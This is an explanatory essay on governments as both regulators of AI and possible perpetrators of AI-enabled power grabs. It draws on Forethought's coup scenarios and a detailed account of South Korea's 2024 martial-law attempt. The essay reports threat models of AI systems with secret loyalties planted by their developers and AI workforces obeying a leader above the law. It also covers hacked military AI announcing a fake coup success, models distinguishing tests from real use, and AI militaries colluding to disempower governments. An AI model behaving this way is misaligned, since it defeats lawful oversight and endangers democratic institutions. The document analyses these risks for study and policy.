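# Governments as regulators of AI and as possible perpetrators of AI power grabs

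## The state's two roles in AI: regulator and possible usurper

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) by writing rules for the companies that build it and trying to keep its most dangerous abilities away from criminals, terrorists and hostile states. They also command armies and police forces and have legal authority over AI companies, so their leaders could use AI against the elections, courts and laws that limit them. Political theorists have worried for centuries about rulers who use public office to escape legal limits, but this concern has only recently been applied to AI, and the state is still the protector in most AI safety policy.

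Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the few organisations that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A power grab means taking or entrenching political power by getting around elections, courts or other legal limits. It does not have to involve soldiers, and much of it can be formally legal.

### Governance against misuse

Misuse, in AI policy, is the deliberate use of AI to do serious harm. People who write about it usually picture an outsider, such as a fraudster, a hacker or someone trying to make a pathogen. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) is an early account of how to respond. Anderljung and Hazell divide a harmful act into the steps a perpetrator must complete, which they call the Misuse Chain, and look for steps where an intervention could stop it. An intervention might limit who can use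 a model, what they may use it for, what the model will output, or who can obtain the resources to build one. Such limits also hinder legitimate users, a problem they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They therefore recommend these limits only when the possible harm is high, other measures fall short and a targeted limit exists.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have since turned the idea into a procedure in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which gives the example of a hacker who wants help attacking critical infrastructure. The developer works out which abilities such an attack would require, tests the model on tasks that stand in for those abilities, and sets a score above which it will treat the model as dangerous. A model that scores below the threshold needs no special precautions. If a model exceeds it, the developer trains the model to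 refuse harmful requests, monitors users for attempts to get round the refusals, restricts the riskiest functions to vetted customers, and protects the model's trained parameters from theft. A "red team" then attacks these defences, with some extra advantages because a real attacker might put in more effort.

Governments add legal force to this, mainly through four instruments. In testing, the developer or a public institute checks whether a model can do something dangerous. In release review, officials can examine a model before the developer is allowed or expected to release it. User screening requires companies to check who their customers are and what they want the model for. Chip controls, usually export licences, determine who can buy the specialised processors that frontier models run on.

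The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, finds that evidence of how well these measures work in practice remains limited. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most such measures were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law.

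### The state as defender

The adversary in this scheme is nearly always someone other than the developer's own government. Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that a user causes "against the intent of the developer". That definition would cover an official who used a model in ways its developer had forbidden, but not a government that had won the developer's consent or taken the developer over, because the user and developer would then want the same thing.

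Other work in the field describes similar actors. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), is a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research of AI that companies use internally. Its examples of possible abusers are rogue employees, foreign powers, terrorist groups and rival firms. Stix and colleagues also take seriously the chance that a company, or a faction inside one, could gather enough power to disrupt democratic institutions. In their recommendations, though, government agencies receive safety information and help plan for emergencies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has headings under malicious use for criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. It mentions state-associated hackers there, but has no heading for a government's use of AI to escape its constitutional limits.

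The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, lists misuse and crime among the most pressing present risks, alongside threats to reliable information and critical systems. It also assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. It acknowledges that military AI brings serious risks but leaves it out of scope, which excludes the armed forces, the part of the state best equipped to carry out a coup.

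The assumption is a reasonable starting point. A company can close a user's account, but only a state can arrest the user, compel rival companies to take the same precautions, or respond to an attack from another country. Companies also have weak incentives to prevent the many AI harms that fall on third parties, and a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor. Most governments can also claim some public mandate, which no AI company's board has.

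Some critics think the state should have almost no role in regulating AI. *Misalignment by design*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in the United States, argues that the greatest danger may be a government that grows more powerful through AI. It reasons that AI cuts the cost of monitoring people, classifying them and predicting what they will do, and that officials who have these abilities will come under pressure to use them. The institute concludes that the federal government should mostly not regulate AI, and that existing law on fraud, negligence and coercion can deal with the harms. The mechanism is plausible, but the conclusion follows less clearly from it. An agency can buy surveillance software from an unregulated industry at least as easily as from a regulated one, and imposing liability afterwards is a poor way to deal with an engineered pandemic.

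### A government strong enough to protect

James Madison (1788) described the underlying difficulty in *The Federalist 51*, one of a series of essays urging Americans to ratify the new US Constitution. He wrote that the framers had to "first enable the government to control the governed" and then "oblige it to control itself". He considered dependence on the people the primary control on government, but thought experience had taught the need for "auxiliary precautions".

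Madison's precautions depend on the people who hold office. He wanted each branch of government to be independent, so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another branch, and no control over their pay. Officeholders should have both the legal means and a personal motive to resist encroachment, so that one person's ambition checks another's. Dividing power between the federal government and the states adds another safeguard. Madison expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he wanted it split into two chambers and thought the executive might need strengthening. Worries about AI mostly concern the executive instead, because it commands the soldiers, police and agencies that would use AI.

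Two centuries later, the political scientist Barry Weingast restated the problem for economists in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (1995). He observed that a government strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts is also strong enough to confiscate its citizens' wealth. Markets need that protection, so weakening the state until it threatens nobody would not solve the problem. They also need limited government, which Weingast defines as institutions that credibly commit the state to honouring economic and political rights. A commitment is credible when rulers would lose by breaking it. Weingast traced how such limits arose in England and the United States, and gave much of the credit to federalism, the division of authority among levels of government.

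The argument applies to AI with little change. A regulator that can stop anyone from running a dangerous model can also decide who may have a powerful one, and officials who inspect every new model will know better than most people what the most capable ones can do. Their promise to use these powers only against criminals is only as reliable as the institutions that would punish them for breaking it.

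AI might also weaken Madison's primary control, the government's dependence on the people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that governments depend on citizens for more than votes. States have needed citizens to staff the administration, pay taxes and serve in the army, and the historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed rulers towards more inclusive and responsive institutions. The threat of an uprising has also restrained the worst abuses. If AI systems replaced clerks, taxpayers and soldiers, rulers would have less reason to maintain citizens' cooperation. This is a forecast, since no state runs that way today. States that do not tax their citizens are a partial precedent. People there take less part in politics, and the government can keep elites and the military loyal by handing out wealth.

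### How leaders take power from inside

Political scientists have terms for power grabs by people who already govern, most of them drawn from cases unrelated to AI. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo 2016) describes the self-coup, or executive coup, in which a freely elected leader suspends the constitution to amass power in one sweep, as President Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. More broadly, the term covers any unlawful seizure of extra power by a leader already in office, for example by closing the legislature. Bermeo counted five executive coups in the 1990s and, among the world's democracies, only one between 2000 and 2013, in Niger.

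Executive aggrandizement is slower and, on her account, more common. An elected leader weakens the checks on the office one by one, through referendums, new laws or a friendly majority in parliament, so the leader can present each change as having a democratic mandate. Turkey is her main example. In 2010, voters approved constitutional changes that let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts.

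Bermeo explains why opponents find gradual erosion hard to resist. Changes to electoral commissions or court procedures seldom provoke mass protests, and a government can dismiss the judges and journalists who do object as special interests. She is still fairly hopeful, because gradual erosion leaves some institutions in place that can later help repair the others. *Democracy in Trouble*, which compares democracies that survived leaders who eroded them with similar ones that did not, is less encouraging. The survivors owed a good deal to major blunders by the incumbents, which a constitution cannot guarantee.

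Leaders can take either route more easily after security-service capture, which means filling the leadership of the army, police or intelligence services with people loyal to a person or faction instead of the law. François Duvalier, elected president of Haiti in 1957, replaced senior army officers with loyalists and built up a militia, the Tonton Macoutes, that answered to him. Control of a service is more useful to a leader when no court can review its work. Bermeo recounts that in Turkey, a presidential appointee heads the National Intelligence Organization, and a new law allowed it to collect data from any entity in the country without a judge's permission.

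Emergency powers are legal powers that a government may use only after declaring a crisis, and they are subject to fewer checks than usual. Nearly every state has them, for good reasons. In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, obtained a declaration of emergency days after a court voided her election. Over the next 21 months her government jailed opponents, censored newspapers and postponed a general election, which she lost when she called it in 1977.

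Nationalization, or state ownership of an industry, is usually lawful and often popular. The British government took over the country's coal mines in 1947 with a mandate from its election victory. "Soft" nationalization leaves companies in private hands but directs them through contracts, orders and rules. In 1942, American car makers stopped building civilian cars on government orders and made tanks and aircraft instead, while remaining private firms. Stix and colleagues mention in a footnote that AI companies might one day merge with government projects or be soft-nationalized. Neither kind of nationalization is a power grab in itself, but both reduce the number of people outside government who can refuse its demands.

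### Who could seize power, and what would stop them

A perfectly obedient model can still help someone seize power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause catastrophe, includes the case in which power shifts between people while the technology behaves as its operators intend. The paper also holds that concentrated power does not by itself establish catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

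Meeting that standard requires identifying who could seize power. A head of government is the obvious candidate, but an intelligence chief, a ruling party or a company working with officials might also try. Each would start with different legal powers and need to win over different people.

An AI workforce with singular loyalty, meaning one that obeys a single leader above the law or the institution it serves, could help a usurper by doing jobs for which a leader now needs thousands of willing people. Regulation can supply other tools, such as customer records, a veto over new models, or exceptional access, which is a built-in way for authorities to reach data or systems that are otherwise closed to outsiders. A tool designed against terrorists may help a usurper a great deal or hardly at all, depending on who operates it and what it records.

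Courts, legislatures and elections are the formal checks on a government that might use AI to seize power. Bureaucratic refusal, in which officials or soldiers decline, delay or expose orders they think unlawful or wrong, is a less formal check that may still constrain a leader who has already packed the courts. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run with enough computing power, might also serve as a check because they make it harder for a government to monopolise AI. However, they also make the same abilities available to the criminals whom misuse policy is meant to stop.

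## Why some researchers put governments among the likeliest to seize power with AI

Rulers who break the law need other people to help them, or at least to stand aside. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI could end that dependence and let one person, or a very small group, take over a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote the report for Forethought, an AI strategy research institute. They think the biggest risks come from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and that even an established democracy could fall this way.

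Davidson and his co-authors have in mind AI far more capable than anything that existed when their report appeared in April 2025. It would outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and it could control robots that fully replace soldiers. They noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought such systems plausible within five or ten years.

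### Three risk factors

The most important risk factor for governments is singular loyalty, because an AI workforce that obeys only the leader has no members who might refuse an illegal order. Forethought does not expect singular loyalty by default, because it expects people to scrutinise military and government AI and press for it to follow the law. However, two of its scenarios describe how that pressure could fail.

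In the military scenario, officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers as tension with a rival power rises. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and nobody wants to delay deployment. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so the robots will carry out illegal orders in some circumstances. In the government scenario, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI that puts presidential directives first and makes only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the media protest, but the courts let the president go ahead.

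The difficulty is partly that leaders have legitimate authority. An AI system may lack the context to judge whether an order is lawful, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what the law requires. An army would have little use for a system that refused every doubtful order.

The second risk factor is secret loyalty, in which a system appears to serve the institution using it but works for someone else. Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects a greater danger here than officials. A chief executive could order the company's AI researchers to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would pass it on to the next, until compromised systems reached the army.

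This counts against ranking governments as the likeliest to seize power, but a president needs secrecy much less than a company does. Davidson explained why in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (August 2025). A company that plants a secret loyalty must hide it from its own staff, from auditors and from anyone who invents a better test years later. A president can publicly demand loyal systems, call the demand legitimate and defeat opponents along the way.

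The third factor is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. If everyone had equally good AI, a usurper's opponents could use theirs to resist. Forethought expects rising costs, faster AI progress and government centralisation to leave fewer frontier projects, and fewer people inside each project to have unrestricted use of its best models. A head of state with that access could ask for political advice on getting loyal AI systems into the army, then for a technical assessment of whether they were loyal enough to support a coup. Davidson is less sure that exclusive access would be enough if the leader never managed to deploy loyal systems.

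### From the president's office to a coup

In Forethought's "executive coup" scenario, which does not require robot soldiers, a head of state cites national security to move all frontier AI development into a new government agency. He gains personal and exclusive use of a huge AI workforce with superhuman skill in political strategy, persuasion and legal analysis. His party wins landslide victories with finely tuned messages and targeted influence campaigns. He then uses AI to watch the population and bring selective lawsuits against his opponents. After his AI systems carry out a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, he blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. By the end, he has so much influence over public opinion, and faces so few effective checks, that he dissolves the legislature and installs his own governing body without serious opposition.

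Elected leaders have done most of this without AI. Davidson's best example of the whole process is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy in the middle of the twentieth century that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. In the scenario, AI does a great deal of expert work without the risk that human staff would resign or talk to a journalist. That matters most for the faked foreign attack, which many skilled people would otherwise have to keep secret. The scenario also depends heavily on its first step. If other developers kept models of similar quality, opposition parties, courts and newspapers could get comparable advice, which is one reason Forethought warns against centralising AI development.

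Military officers have a different route to power. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that most soldiers will side with whoever they expect to win a coup, because they do not want to fight one another. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that they have already won, or gather the senior generals, declare that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. This can let a minority win if the soldiers who oppose the coup never find out that they are the majority.

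In one of Forethought's scenarios, the same logic applies to an army that is still made up of people but relies on a single AI system for strategic advice. A handful of officers with clearance to use the most advanced hacking tools break into the system and make it tell all military personnel at once that their coup has broad support and has already succeeded. In another scenario, a president with exclusive use of such tools hacks the army's robots, disables some and imposes martial law with the rest. Forethought adds that a head of state could abuse procurement procedures to build a personal guard.

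### Premise one: incumbents have force, legal cover and access

Researchers who rank governments high argue that people in office already have force, legal cover and access to the strongest AI, that AI removes their need for other people's cooperation, and that the controls that stop ordinary users from misusing AI do not apply to them.

History supports the parts about force and legal cover, but the best-known numbers are not the most relevant. Forethought cites over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Its references include a dataset by Powell and Thyne, who define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive. Their count shows that insiders can topple a government, but it leaves out sitting leaders who seize extra power. Totals also vary with the definition. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 events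 and classes 472 of them as realised coups.

The political scientists John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright provide better evidence on incumbents. In Asia Times in December 2024, they described their dataset of 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945. More than four in five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coup attempts. A third of the 46 took place in the most recent decade, and self-coups have been the leading cause of democratic breakdown since the early 1990s. Chin and Wright's category is wider than Bermeo's executive coups because it includes attempts to overturn a lost election, but it excludes power grabs that follow constitutional procedure.

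Leaders presumably attempt self-coups when they expect to win, so the average president would succeed less often than four times in five. Forty-six cases is also a small sample. Even so, self-coups succeed much more often than ordinary coups, as one would expect if holding office helps.

Slower erosion of democracy is more widespread. V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that rates democracies with the help of thousands of country experts, found that 44 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2025. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28 of them were democracies when the decline began, and that democracy has broken down in 15 of those. The most common tactic was government censorship of the media, which worsened in 32 of the 44 countries. Some of these countries, such as Myanmar and Burkina Faso, had military coups, but in many others the government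 in office weakened democracy.

The figure of 15 in 28 covers only declines still under way, so it does not give the odds for declining democracies in general. It excludes Brazil and Poland, where voters replaced their governments before democracy broke down, and South Korea, whose institutions defeated a president's attempt at martial law in 2024. These cases support a common reply to Forethought, that mature democracies survive. Chin and Wright partly agree. They say self-coups do not typically happen in long-established democracies such as the United States, although they classify Donald Trump's efforts to overturn the 2020 election result as an attempted self-coup.

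Davidson accepts that age protects a democracy from military coups, but not that it protects against executive ones, and recent US data support him. V-Dem scores liberal democracy from 0 to 1, and the US score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. Its measure of how far Congress constrains the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year. Nord and colleagues call this the fastest executive aggrandizement in modern history. Since 2000, only six countries have had a larger one-year fall in the overall score, five after military coups and the sixth, Tunisia, after a self-coup. These scores are expert judgements, and the ratings for elections stayed stable, partly because V-Dem reassesses them only in election years. Even so, a fall this large is hard to reconcile with the idea that age protects a democracy from its own executive.

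The premise is weakest on access, because companies build the strongest models and use them first. Davidson concedes that an AI company has exclusive access by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene substantially to get it. Incumbents already have force and legal authority, but their power over frontier AI is mostly the power to make demands of those who control it.

### Premise two: AI removes the need for cooperation

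When self-coups fail, it is usually because people stop cooperating. Chin and Wright found that most failures happen when military and party elites defect, sometimes because large crowds make soldiers nervous. GIGA, a German research institute for area studies, reports a scholarly consensus that a self-coup succeeds only with at least tacit support from the security services. If democracies survive because soldiers and officials can refuse to take part, they become less safe as leaders replace those people with AI.

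No government can yet do without human soldiers and officials. Forethought says the danger of AI systems loyal to one person depends on AI becoming much more advanced than it was in early 2025 and being widely used in armies and ministries. But partial automation could be enough. Davidson told Filan that a usurper might succeed with a tenth of the military's AI systems if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Outside the army, governments often have legal powers they cannot fully use because they lack staff. Cheap AI labour would let a leader apply those laws selectively to opponents and expand surveillance.

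Technical obstacles could slow this down. In August 2025, Davidson thought AI was already close to the best humans at persuasion, but expected strategic planning to come later than coding or mathematics, because training offers little clear feedback on how political manoeuvres turn out. He also expects an automated military to consist of hundreds of different systems that interact in complicated ways, which he raised as an obstacle to a company that wanted hidden control of an army. This would be less of an obstacle for a president, who can openly give orders to the whole army, but people would still have to procure and set up each system, and they could refuse or raise the alarm, at least until the work was finished.

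Some researchers doubt that a usurper would get loyal AI. If developers cannot reliably make AI do what anyone wants, a system that seems loyal to the president might be pursuing its own aims and take power first. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) sketches an outcome in which the AI systems that run the American and Chinese militaries cooperate to disempower both governments. Davidson ranks AI takeover first in importance and AI-enabled coups second, though he thinks additional work on coups is worth more because so few people do it.

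He answers that a coup can go ahead either way. A president who knew his AI was unreliable would be foolish to give it an army, but one who wrongly believed it was loyal would still stage the coup and then lose power to the machines. Progress on alignment could even make a coup more tempting, because leaders would have good reason to trust their machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligent AI as a separate challenge from takeover by AI, and argues against the view that everything depends on alignment.

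### Premise three: misuse controls exempt them

The evidence here is thin. Forethought expects developers to restrict dangerous capabilities increasingly tightly, but thinks presidents and senior officers could plausibly cite national security to insist on using them, and argues that employees would find this hard to prevent. This is a prediction about future governments, and Forethought's report gives no case in which it has happened.

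Some of the controls still apply to governments. A model that refuses to help plan an illegal arrest will also refuse a minister who uses the same version, and a developer can write limits into a government contract, as Forethought recommends. Other controls do nothing against an incumbent. A defence ministry will easily pass customer screening, and a release review does not restrain the officials who conduct it.

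An AI model's refusals and the developer's contract terms restrain a head of state only while the developer is free to insist on them. They protect nobody from a government that can order the developer to supply a version without safeguards or can take over the company.

### A calculation with invented numbers

A rough calculation helps show where people who accept most of this would still disagree. It covers one large democracy with frontier AI companies over ten years. The risk from each kind of actor is the number of people in a position to try to seize power, times the chance that a given one of them tries, times the chance that an attempt succeeds. All the numbers are illustrative.

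| Actor | Number | Chance each tries | Chance an attempt succeeds | Expected successful seizures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 |
| Company head | 5 | 1% | 10% | 0.005 |
| Head of state | 2 | 5% | 40% | 0.04 |

Outsiders make a hundred attempts in total but are still by far the least likely to seize power. To match heads of state, their chance of success would have to rise to 1 in 2,500. The table covers only seizures of power, so it doesn't show whether terrorists are less dangerous overall. A terrorist could release a pathogen without having to govern a country afterwards.

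The figure for heads of state is 0.04, eight times the 0.005 for company heads. It stays higher under some large changes to the assumptions. If heads of state were no more inclined to try than company heads, at 1%, their figure would fall to 0.008. If company heads had the same 40% chance of success as heads of state, theirs would rise to 0.02.

The order could change if one company gets so far ahead that the state can no longer coerce it. Only that company's head then matters. If this person's chance of success is 90%, the figure for companies becomes 1 × 1% × 90%, or 0.009. That is less than a quarter of the figure for heads of state if a president's attempt would still succeed 40% of the time, but a president whose army depends on the company's AI could hardly count on that. On these numbers, the company head ranks higher once the president's chance of success falls below 9%.

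Multiplying the columns also ignores the link between the chance of succeeding and the chance of trying. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a statistical study of coups and of leaders who extend their own power, finds that plotters' expected chance of success significantly affects whether they attempt a coup. If AI doubled a president's or a chief executive's chance of success, and that doubled the chance of an attempt, the expected number of seizures would quadruple.

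### A company stronger than the state

Cotra argues that a company could reach that position. For the last couple of years, the leading AI companies' capabilities have been within a few months of one another. If AI begins to greatly speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a vast gap in ability, and neither human institutions nor rival systems could defend against the leader's AI. The police and armed forces would then have to rely on that company for protection, even from its own products. Cotra writes that if the company had trained its models to obey the chief executive, the government would in effect be in the hands of foreign double agents. Or the company could sell nothing and use its models to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

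This is the strongest argument for putting companies first, and it depends on fast AI progress. Until a company's lead becomes decisive, the police can reach its offices, data centres and staff, and its government can see it pulling ahead. In a Forethought scenario, the government acts too late. Officials try to break up an AI company over its monopoly power, and the chief executive has his robot workforce build an army of small drones. With slower progress, officials would have time to step in, and the more alarming the company looked, the easier it would be to justify taking control of it. Linch, a reader, made this point in a comment on Cotra's essay, suggesting that partial or full nationalization is much more likely, with the executive branch deciding what frontier models are trained to value and when companies may release them.

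Cotra proposes two rules to keep the leading company in check. Companies would have to sell outsiders any model they use internally and train their models to obey the law instead of the company. A third party would need to verify that they comply. If a government agency did this, it would need to inspect the country's strongest models and how developers train them, which would give officials some of the access they now lack.

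## South Korea, 2024: martial law and the soldiers who held back

Yoon Suk Yeol, the elected president of South Korea, declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to stop parliament from cancelling it. The attempt collapsed within about six hours, partly because many of the people who received his orders carried them out slowly or not at all. South Korean courts have since reconstructed much of what happened that night, so the case is unusually good evidence of how far a self-coup depends on other people's cooperation.

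### What a declaration of emergency unlocks

South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency, after the cabinet has deliberated. In its strongest form, martial law suspends the usual rules on warrants, speech, the press and assembly. A general appointed by the president then takes authority over all administrative and judicial matters, as Reuters explained in *South Korea's short-lived martial law*. The general has no authority over the National Assembly, and the president must lift martial law if a majority of all 300 Assembly members (at least 151) requests it.

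The courts can also review a declaration of martial law. Hong's *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* quotes the Constitutional Court's test, which requires an actual crisis that the police cannot manage alone. But the court applied that test to Yoon four months later, and the Assembly's vote was the only formal check that could work on the night itself.

In the United States, the president can declare a national emergency without consulting anyone, and doing so makes powers in many statutes available. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, counted 123 such powers when it first published its inventory in 2018, and the list has since grown. One of them lets the president close radio stations or take them over. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto its resolution, so in practice opponents need two-thirds of both chambers.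 Congress voted twice in 2019 to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he lawfully vetoed both resolutions. Yoon had no such veto, so to keep martial law in force he had to prevent the National Assembly from voting to end it.

### Loyalists at the top

Before the decree, Yoon had put men he trusted in charge of the services he would need. Kim Yong-hyun, who had attended Yoon's high school, ran the presidential guard until Yoon made him defence minister in September 2024. Yeo In-hyung, who also went to the school, had led the Defense Counterintelligence Command, the armed forces' internal security agency, since 2023. Yoon also gave the Army Special Warfare Command to Kwak Jong-geun, a general who had never served in it. Earlier governments had passed Kwak over for promotion three times.

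Opposition politicians noticed the pattern and warned that the president might be preparing for martial law. At his confirmation hearing, Kim Yong-hyun dismissed the idea and said he doubted the army would go along with it.

Some of the preparations needed only loyal commanders. The Seoul High Court found on 4 December 2026 that Yoon had approved drone flights into North Korea to provoke a response that would justify martial law. It sentenced him and Kim Yong-hyun to 23 years each and Yeo to ten, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). The flights are the nearest real counterpart to the faked foreign attack in Forethought's executive coup scenario. They probably required less from lower-ranking personnel, because a drone crew could believe they were an ordinary military operation.

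### The night of 3 to 4 December

Yoon announced martial law on television at 10:23 p.m., saying that "anti-state forces" were plotting rebellion. At 10:40 the main opposition party called an emergency session of parliament, and its leader, Lee Jae-myung, urged every lawmaker to get to the building. Han Dong-hoon, who led Yoon's own party, also called for the decree to be annulled, according to Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul*. Martial law took effect at 11 p.m., and a proclamation banned all activity by parliament, regional assemblies and political parties.

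*SPECIAL NOTE: The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* (2025), an English translation of the Constitutional Court's verdict, describes the orders that followed. Yoon telephoned the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, six times, and Cho ordered a complete blockade of the Assembly. Some lawmakers climbed over the wall and others never got in. Troops also entered the National Election Commission, confiscated the phones of staff on duty and filmed its computer systems. Kim Yong-hyun told Yeo to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the speaker of the Assembly and the party leaders.

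Crowds gathered outside as busloads of police arrived. ABC News' *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* describes protesters who surrounded an armoured vehicle and blocked it until police cleared them away. Helicopters brought special forces shortly before midnight, and soldiers broke windows to get into the main building, where parliamentary staff had piled furniture against the doors. Yoon told Kwak that the lawmakers did not seem to have a quorum yet, and ordered him to "break down the doors, go in and drag out all the people".

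At about 1 a.m. the 190 lawmakers who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law. The soldiers soon began to leave, but Yoon did not lift the decree until about 4:30.

### Who obeyed, who delayed and who refused

The people at the top mostly obeyed. Kim Yong-hyun passed on the orders, Cho closed the Assembly, and Yeo tried to trace the people on the list. Much of the resistance came from officials and officers one or two levels below them.

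Yeo needed help from the National Intelligence Service to find his targets. Its first deputy director, Hong Jang-won, testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to support the counterintelligence command. Hong also testified that he began writing down the names Yeo read out, but stopped. Yoon's lawyers attacked the credibility of Hong and Kwak, but the court accepted both men's testimony as fact, The Asia Business Daily reported.

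Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command told the Constitutional Court that his superior had ordered him to enter the National Assembly and bring the lawmakers out. He objected, and told the approaching reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the Assembly. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, of the same command, delayed the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because their request to enter the capital's airspace did not state a purpose.

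Officers who faced prosecution had good reason to exaggerate their reluctance. Kwak told lawmakers that he thought the order to drag people out was illegal and had held his soldiers back, but one of his brigade commanders later testified that Kwak had passed the order on. The general finding that soldiers held back is better supported than any single officer's account. The Constitutional Court attributed the Assembly's quick vote to the resistance of citizens and the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police.

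Yoon's plan had other weaknesses. The court that later convicted him of insurrection found that the plan was not highly sophisticated and that there had been efforts to limit live ammunition and physical force. If Yoon had arrested the party leaders before going on television, he might have needed less from the soldiers at the Assembly. Still, he controlled the leadership of several services and could not get 190 people out of the Assembly building, because that required the cooperation of officers he had not chosen.

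### Removal and trials

Most of Yoon's party boycotted a first impeachment vote on 7 December. A week later 204 members voted to impeach him, four more than the constitution requires. This suspended his powers, but he still had the presidential guard. On 3 January 2025 about 200 guards and soldiers kept investigators from arresting him at his residence, but most of the guards no longer resisted when the investigators returned on 15 January. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office on 4 April.

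On 19 February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. The court reasoned that martial law is a constitutional power, but a president who uses it to disable parliament by force for a substantial period subverts the constitutional order, even without prolonged fighting or much bloodshed, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. Kim Yong-hyun received 30 years and the police chief 12. The court acquitted a retired colonel and a police official because prosecutors had not shown that either defendant knew of the unconstitutional aim and agreed to it. Both sides appealed. Prosecutors want the death penalty, and the Seoul High Court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

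One of Yoon's convictions is already final. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld his seven-year sentence for bypassing the cabinet, falsifying the martial law proclamation and using the guards to resist arrest (Kim Tong-hyung, Associated Press, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). On 26 November the court upheld his acquittal on a perjury charge, the first of his acquittals to become final (The Korea Times, *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case*, 2026).

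The court also ruled on when officials who go along with such a plan are guilty of insurrection. It ordered a retrial of the former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, whom the High Court had sentenced to 15 years. Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026) reports that the court found him not guilty for helping to summon ministers before the declaration, but ruled that he took part in the insurrection afterwards by pressing them to sign the decree and discussing blockading the Assembly and cutting electricity and water to media outlets.

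### When the soldiers comply

Tunisia's soldiers showed no such reluctance to act for their president, Kais Saied. On 25 July 2021 he invoked an emergency article of the constitution, dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament. Soldiers closed the parliament building and turned away the speaker, Rached Ghannouchi, early the next morning. The article required parliament to remain in session and allowed the speaker to ask a constitutional court whether the emergency should continue, but Tunisia had never set up that court. Saied ruled by decree, dissolved parliament in March 2022 and brought in a new constitution that summer.

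Tunisia and South Korea differed in public opinion as well as in whether soldiers obeyed. Many Tunisians were tired of their parliament and celebrated in the streets when Saied suspended it, whereas the crowd in Seoul had come to defend the National Assembly. Soldiers are presumably more willing to close a parliament when the public supports the closure.

Larger samples also suggest that defection matters. Both countries fit Chin and Wright's finding that self-coups mostly fail when military and party elites defect. The best-known study of mass protest, Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), examined 323 campaigns against governments or occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent ones. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected, and large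 nonviolent campaigns were the most likely to cause defections. Part of the correlation between defection and success must arise because soldiers also desert governments they can see are losing.

### The same night with automated forces

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes two ways human security forces restrain a government. They can overthrow it, or let someone else do so, if it antagonises them or does too much harm to the part of the population they come from. They can also refuse particular orders, as whole organisations or as individuals. Automation would weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance might let a state break up protests before they put any pressure on it.

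The second restraint was the most visible one in Seoul. None of the court findings described here involves AI, so any claim about what automation would have changed is counterfactual. Some steps are much easier than others to imagine happening without willing people.

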